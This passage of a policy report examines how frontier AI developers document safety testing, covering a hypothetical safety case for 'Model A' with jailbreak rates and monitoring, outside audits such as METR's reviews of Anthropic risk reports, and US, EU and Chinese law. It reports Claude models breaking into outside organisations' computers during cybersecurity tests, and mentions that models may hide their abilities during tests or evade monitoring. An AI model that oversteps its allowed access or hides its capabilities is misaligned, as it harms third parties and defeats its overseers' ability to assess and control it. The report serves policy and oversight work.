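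| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's critical threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could fall below it if a rival model was equally dangerous.

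The companies did much better at describing how they make the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on their procedures for approving or refusing a model, but none stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

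These scores are for documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Another assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced.

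A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A typical company could therefore improve a great deal without devising any new commitments.

### A safety case for Model A

A safety case, which UL 4600 requires for driverless vehicles, is a document that connects a claim to its evidence by an argument. Its writers divide large claims into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. Model A's developer would need a branch of the argument for every serious threat. The biology branch could start from the claim that releasing Model A with its current safeguards will not significantly increase the chance that someone with basic training makes a dangerous pathogen.

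The inability argument fails because Model A's small trial couldn't rule out a large uplift. The developer therefore has to assume that Model A could help, and has to rely on the safeguards. Suppose the developer has the following evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attempts rarely work | No useful answers in 1,000 attempts, so a failure rate probably below 0.3% | An attacker who learns from each refusal |
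| An amateur needs sustained help | Specialists estimate at least 30 useful answers over three months of laboratory work | A tool that shortens the work |
| A universal jailbreak won't last | In practice runs, staff noticed one within two days and closed it in three more | A jailbreak that the monitoring misses |
| Nobody can run Model A without its safeguards | Customers never receive the weights, and a security review found no route for outsiders to take them | Theft by an employee |

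Suppose the developer also suspends an account after 20 blocked biology requests. If the safeguards fail on 0.3% of requests, an amateur would need about 10,000 attempts to collect 30 useful answers and would lose about 500 accounts. This is good evidence that the safeguards protect against someone who just keeps asking.

An attacker with a universal jailbreak wouldn't need 10,000 attempts. The developer answers that each jailbreak would work for about five days, so an amateur would need about 18 in a row to have help throughout the three months. This assumes that later questions depend on what happened in the laboratory, because one jailbreak would be enough if the amateur could ask everything useful on the first day.

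The European Commission's Code requires a safety margin at this point to allow for weak testing, later gains in ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The developer could check whether its argument still holds if closing a jailbreak takes three times as long. An amateur would then need six jailbreaks in a row instead of 18, which is still a lot but leaves a much smaller margin.

On this evidence, releasing Model A on January 18, 2027 looks defensible with conditions:

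- The weights stay on the developer's servers.
- Every account keeps the biology filters unless the developer has vetted the user.
- If a universal jailbreak stays open for more than seven days, the developer blocks the affected biology topics until it has closed the gap.
- No tool that orders biological materials or controls laboratory equipment goes live without new tests.
- The approval lapses on July 18, 2027.

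An executive with no role in product development should sign the decision and write down the remaining doubts. The largest doubt is about theft by an employee, because the security review covered only outsiders. A more cautious executive could reasonably postpone the release until someone had tested for that too.

### Objections to safety cases

Model A's main claim depends heavily on the word "significantly", and there is no agreed limit on how much risk a developer may impose on everyone else. The EU Code allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. But each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for "acceptable".

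A written safety case at least lets a regulator see which risks a company has accepted, and reject them, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

Another objection is that the people who write a safety case usually know what it is supposed to conclude. Model A's staff had a release date before they had results. Aircraft makers also write their own evidence, but a regulator can refuse approval. Inside an AI company, the nearest equivalent is a group whose job is to find faults in the case. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, though the company's leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic collects internal criticism of its risk reports and shares the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, but its chief executive and the officer responsible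 for the policy usually make the decision.

Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI assessment scored 10% or below for having anyone able to challenge management. Until that changes, a safety case deserves little trust unless outsiders have reviewed it.

Critics also object that safety cases come from industries that change slowly. Engineers there improved their methods by studying accidents over decades, but an AI accident might be irreversible, and a model might hide its abilities during a test. Ziosi and colleagues add that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

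When technology changes quickly, a safety case has an advantage over a fixed list of required tests, which could go out of date without anyone noticing. The safety case lists the assumption behind each claim, so staff can see which parts to redo when something changes. This helps only if someone is required to check whether the assumptions still hold.

### What should reopen the record

Model A's record describes one set of weights, used by particular users with particular tools and safeguards. At least six kinds of change could make the record wrong, and the EU Code deals with all of them.

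| Change | What it could undo in Model A's record | Treatment in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Potentially any test result, because the weights are different | Named as a ground for updating the report |
| New tools | The estimate that an amateur needs three months of help | Named |
| Larger running budgets | Low scores from tests that stopped the model early | Named |
| Wider access | Assumptions about who the users are | Covered, as a material change in use |
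| A broken safeguard | The claim that jailbreaks don't last | Covered, if it undermines the reasons for release |
| An incident or near miss | The threat model | Named, even if it involved a similar model |

Developments elsewhere, such as a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results, can also be a reason to reopen the record. Companies tend to neglect these changes. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or below for tracking outside factors, such as how skilled attackers are or how cheaply they can bring out a model's abilities.

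If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, the European Commission requires the developer to finish the new assessment and report before the change reaches the market. If something else triggers the update, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time". Initial reports of serious incidents have firmer deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

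California's rule is narrower, requiring a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company that connected an old model to powerful new tools without changing the weights might conclude that it hadn't modified the model.

Under both systems the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change matters, so a fixed expiry date is a useful backstop. Signatories to the EU Code must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or will be followed by a more capable one within a month. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of extra training or a change in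 who can use the model.

In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its retesting interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public.

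Suppose that in March 2027 Model A's developer wants to connect the model to a service that orders DNA. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to complete a new assessment before customers got the tool. It could reuse the parts of the record that still applied, such as the security review. But it would need a new biology trial with the tool connected, because an amateur who could order materials through Model A might need far less than three months of help.

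## Having the record checked by outsiders

Outsiders can check a safety testing record by repeating the tests, by reviewing the developer's argument for release, or by auditing whether staff followed their written procedures. People often call all three "auditing", but each needs different access, and a developer may do well in one and badly in another. The biggest concern about Model A, for example, was that an employee might steal the weights. An outside laboratory could repeat every test in Model A's record, get the same results and learn nothing about the risk of theft. An auditor would have to find out which employees can reach the weights, read the access logs and perhaps try to copy a file out.

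### Three jobs and the access they need

| Job | Access needed | What a checker without it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | The exact version, a version with safeguards removed, the test methods and enough time | That a refusal or a low score means the model lacks the ability |
| Reviewing the argument | The unredacted record, internal documents and staff who answer questions | That the developer left out nothing that would change the conclusion |
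| Auditing the procedures | Logs, systems and staff that the auditor chooses | That staff do what the documents describe |

A tester with an ordinary customer account can start only after release, and can test the model only with its safeguards in place. If Model A refuses a question about pathogens, the tester would need the helpful-only version to find out whether the model can answer it. A customer account is still enough to prove that a safeguard fails, since that takes only one working jailbreak.

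Outside reviewers need documents and discussion with the developer to check a safety argument. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, answered its written questions and let it interview staff for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called several of the supporting claims weak. A reviewer with only the public version couldn't have known whether the redacted passages strengthened or weakened Anthropic's case.

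An audit is most useful when the auditor decides what to examine. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computers during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. An outside auditor given only the original 141,000 transcripts would not have found it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

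### How far testers can see into a model

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels that build on one another.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
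|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with safeguards off | Little more than the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data, and see the probability behind each word | Test methods, and how well the filters perform | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

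If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering a certain question with one dangerous word, a black-box tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A grey-box tester can read the probability directly after asking once. Being able to train the model further also helps testers, because a model that has learned to refuse may start answering after a little training on suitable examples. With white-box access, testers can look for internal signs of dishonesty that don't appear in the output.

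The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues think all three access levels correspond to standards that the Code mentions, from "best practice" at the bottom to "more innovative" at the top. If they are right, a company could argue that the lowest level, AL1, is enough, even for a model that has improved a great deal.

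Testers also run short of time. Apollo Research (a private evaluation group) and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can reuse existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. An outside tester given the Code's 20 business days who started on Model A on December 14 would finish on January 12, allowing for the holidays. The developer would then have three working days before the planned release to fix any problems found.

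Deeper access creates risks and extra work for the developer. Testers can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it produces, and a dishonest tester could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Staff also have to supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these problems by keeping the weights on their own servers, using accounts that expire, and letting testers read sensitive documents only on site. That seems right, since companies have already accepted much of the risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information.

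### How much confidence a check deserves

An access level describes what the checker received, but readers of the finished report also want to know how far to rely on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They think every frontier developer should begin with AAL-1, and that those at the very front should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

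Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An auditor today can catch a careless company and may catch a dishonest one, but can't rule out that a company is hiding something. A rule that treated a clean audit as proof of safety would therefore require more than auditors can deliver.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically if any condition is no longer met. This would suit Model A, whose approval already depends on keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain influence if auditing spread, though the paper openly describes how much auditors can't yet do.

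### What the government tests

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, mainly runs its own tests on developers' models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. It doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can consult government specialists with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking.

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results, so outsiders can't count on learning what the testers found or whether the developer changed anything. CAISI could publish its assessment of Kimi K3 because anyone can download that model's weights. The agreements are also voluntary, like the early-access scheme in Executive Order 14409, and a developer that disliked CAISI's results could still release its model.

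### Why METR agreed with Anthropic but not with its evidence

METR's review of a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of the second job. The section is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reported that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

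Anthropic supported this rating with eight claims. Among other things, it argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop lesser forms of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section for METR, using only the internal version of the report. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

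METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to their safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

These positions are consistent. An engineer can agree that a bridge is safe this year because only bicycles use it, yet reject the builder's calculations about lorries. That agreement holds only while the traffic stays light. METR's agreement with Anthropic similarly rests largely on the argument that the model is unable to cause the harm, which weakens as models improve. A regulator who read only that METR agreed would miss that its main reason is likely to stop applying.

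The unredacted text included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, a review based on one document can't establish that the document is accurate. METR could judge whether Anthropic's facts supported its conclusion, but it would have needed logs and its own tests to find out whether the monitoring worked as described.

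METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring about a different part of an earlier report. In February, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if all 16 had answered "no", the result would have been compatible with 17% of similar employees answering "yes". METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

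On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests had since shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so although it is reassuring, it couldn't have justified the release.

### More access, more redactions

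Four METR researchers later examined Anthropic's research much more closely, spending 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. They also used this access for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

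Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though it had redacted nothing from the lightweight October review. METR was free to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. The second reason is serious, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

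Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact material in limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

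UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the middle receive less information but can publish without permission. Those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a favourable report comes from the bottom tier, readers should ask whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published.

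### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord set no dates. At a meeting on December 3, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

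- By December 31, 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a sensible first goal after the summer's break-ins.

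The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditors may also start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against. Those standards will be internal, so meeting them may prove little.

The accord could still do some good. It covers companies that have been much less open to outside review than Anthropic, and a government can more easily require audits once an auditor is in place. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and several bills in Congress would license private bodies to do similar work.

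### Who chooses and pays

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. A company can also ask several firms how they would approach the job and hire the most accommodating one. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*).

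Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still isn't independent. The tokens would be worth millions of dollars at market prices. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the November assessment. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw.

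METR's record can be read either way. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four of the 2026 reviews described here, but it also published criticisms that a compliant reviewer would have left out. The more damaging point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

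Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. With a waiting period, auditors would lose some recruits, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

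Another remedy is to have someone other than management commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust hadn't done so for the August report.

Pooled funding would go further, with developers paying into a common fund and an independent board assigning the auditors. Suppose the accord's six signatories each paid $20 million a year. If an auditor cost $500,000, including computing and overheads, the fund could pay for 240 people, nearly seven times METR's staff of about 35. The companies could easily afford this, but finding 240 qualified people would be harder. The fund would also need protection from its largest contributors, and a company that didn't like its auditor could leave unless the law required it to stay.

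The US government could instead pay for the work through a federally funded research centre, a private non-profit that serves the government under a long-term contract. RAND and MITRE both run such centres. Developers would have no control over its income, and its staff could work with classified information. Taxpayers would pay for it, and the centre would depend on Congress for its budget and on an administration that might prefer a particular answer. It would also take time to set up and would have to compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying employers.

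### Too few auditors, and too little to audit against

If METR placed six people at each of the accord's six signatories, it would need 36 people, about as many as it employs. Other groups can share the work, but they would need staff who understand both the models and how tests go wrong.

Accreditation could help buyers tell competent auditors from new firms that only market themselves well. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities such as security. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditation doesn't solve the payment problem, though, since listed companies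 still pay their own auditors. It could also make the shortage of auditors worse, because a demanding standard would exclude most of today's small groups. If the standard were easy to meet, weak auditors would gain official approval.

AI auditors mostly lack the validated methods that accredited laboratories in other industries follow. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

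Cotra is right about the hardest questions, but auditors can already answer many simpler ones. They can check whether the tested model's fingerprint matches the released model's, whether the developer ran every test in its plan, whether it left out any results, and whether its monitoring covers every internal use it claims to cover. Failing these checks is a problem regardless of the state of the science. Accreditation could reasonably start with these checks and leave verdicts on catastrophic risk to reviewers who explain their reasoning, as METR does.

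When evidence is confidential, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. At least someone who can act on the evidence would then see it. Regulators would need staff who can understand the report and computers secure enough to store it, because attackers would have good reason to steal a full account of a frontier model's weaknesses.

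## Making release depend on the record by law

An auditor who finds a serious fault in a safety testing record can't stop the release unless a law gives someone that power. No US law yet makes a developer wait for official approval, but several proposals in Congress would let the government block the release of dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced AI. They differ on who does the testing and whether a company has to wait for a decision before release.

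An example helps compare these bills with the laws already in force. Suppose that on January 12, 2027, Model A's outside testers report a universal jailbreak that the developer's monitoring misses. It gets the model to give detailed help with pathogens, so it defeats the developer's argument that jailbreaks won't last. A fix would take two months. Release is planned for January 18, a competitor is about to launch, and the developer's executives want to go ahead. Assume the company is big enough for every law and bill to apply.

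### Publish and proceed

California's SB 53 would allow the release. The developer has to publish its transparency report by January 18, including a summary of its risk assessment and the results. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish the report or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Since a large developer has revenue above $500 million a year, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

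If the developer reports the jailbreak honestly, it can release Model A unless its own safety framework forbids it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that had promised never to release a model with an open universal jailbreak would break the law by releasing Model A, while a company that had promised only to consider a delay could go ahead. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

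New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, works much the same way. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A jailbreak that only testers have used probably wouldn't count as an incident, so neither deadline would apply.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check through annual independent compliance audits, which begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The first audit to cover Model A would therefore begin almost a year after its release at the earliest, after the developer's own six-month approval had lapsed.

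Complying with these laws takes a careful developer very little time, and the laws give customers, journalists and courts something to hold a company to. That may be enough for faults a company can fix afterwards, but it is a weak defence against harm that can't be undone, such as an epidemic.

### File and proceed

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

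If Model A's developer has signed the Code of Practice, it would send the AI Office its Model Report by January 18, or an interim version by then and the full report by February 8. Nobody at the Office has to approve either one, so customers could be using Model A before any official had read about the jailbreak. Once officials had read the report, they could demand more information and test the model themselves. The Commission could then require the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

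The Commission can step in effectively after release only while the developer still controls the model. Model A runs on the developer's servers, so the developer could switch it off soon after receiving an order. If the developer had published the weights, thousands of people might have copies by the time the Commission acted, and an order could not recover them.

The Act requires a company to complete a conformity assessment before selling an AI system for a high-risk use such as hiring. The assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements, and in most cases the company does it itself. A frontier model has no such precondition and can go on sale the day its report arrives. The Framework (2026), a newsletter, reported in April 2026 that the European Parliament and Council had broadly agreed on new dates for the high-risk duties: December 2, 2027 for listed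 high-risk uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Register first

Interim measures that China issued in 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that is open to the public and could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests its model against the national standard, with its 90% pass mark for safe answers. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. The provincial office examines these, may run its own tests on the model, and passes the application to the national office. If the national office accepts it, the service goes on a public list with a filing number. A company that builds a service on a model already on the list can use a lighter local procedure.

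Officials call this process "filing", but in practice companies treat it as permission to launch. The authorities can order a service that launched without filing to suspend operations.

Model A's developer would have to wait for its filing number, however long that took. Yet the jailbreak might not delay the application, because the national standard doesn't test for help with biological weapons. A regulator with the power to stop a launch can therefore still miss the most dangerous fault if its tests don't cover it.

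### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at each release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
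| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier |

The bill's only precondition in the strict sense is that a large developer must have a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The registration covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but nothing about safety tests. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI.

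The government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to act as the main check on developers. An applicant submits a plan that explains how it will test systems, keep its methods up to date, and get developers to fix the faults it finds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, the verifier can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the report before the Under Secretary sees it.

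A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This is a clever way to discourage verifiers from going easy on clients, though the developer still picks its verifier. It could also lead to very long lists of minor faults, because a verifier might lose its licence over any fault it left out.

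Model A's verifier would learn of the jailbreak on January 12. If it decided that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, which include giving help with a biological weapon that isn't publicly available. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains what could follow:

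1. The Secretary issues a provisional order against the release, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. An order issued on January 18 would expire after 45 days, on March 4.
2. If the jailbreak is still open, the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order for 90 days, which would last until June 2.
3. The Secretary renews the order on a fresh finding, or lifts it once the developer has met its conditions.

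The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Ignoring the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully ignoring it would be a crime.

But if the Secretary did nothing, Model A would go on sale as planned. It would also go on sale if the verifier thought the jailbreak was serious but not imminent. The verifier would then record a deficiency in its next report, which might be months away.

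The verifier would also have to decide whether a model's protection is acceptable, which it is if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Companies' own frameworks mostly lack a rule like this, but it could permit a great deal of risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion a year would pass even with a 1% yearly chance of causing $4 trillion of damage, because the expected loss is only $40 billion a year. Most of the benefits might go to the developer and its customers, while everyone else shared the risk.

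The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. Even if a suitable verifier were licensed the day the rules appeared, a developer could go without one for about 18 months after the bill became law.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revised bill would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

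### Approval, a deadline, or government testers

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September. His bill goes further and requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Model A's developer would have to show the regulator the jailbreak and would probably have to fix it before getting approval. Model A would also stay off the market while its application was undecided, whereas FRONTIER allows release if officials do not respond.

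Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That may be true in practice, but the June executive order on early government access expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

The American AI Security Act takes a middle course. It would give the government 30 days to review a model, with the option to extend, but would let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. To keep to its January 18 release date, Model A's developer would have had to start the review on December 19, less than a week into the outside testers' work. If it waited for their report and filed on January 13, the review would end on February 12, a month before the fix was ready, so the government would need to extend it.

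The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. The evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. They would have tested Model A before October 5, 2026, when the developer's engineers started using it, and might have found the jailbreak three months earlier. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

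The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The start date is one of the first things they should reconsider.

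### Leaving the decision to a court

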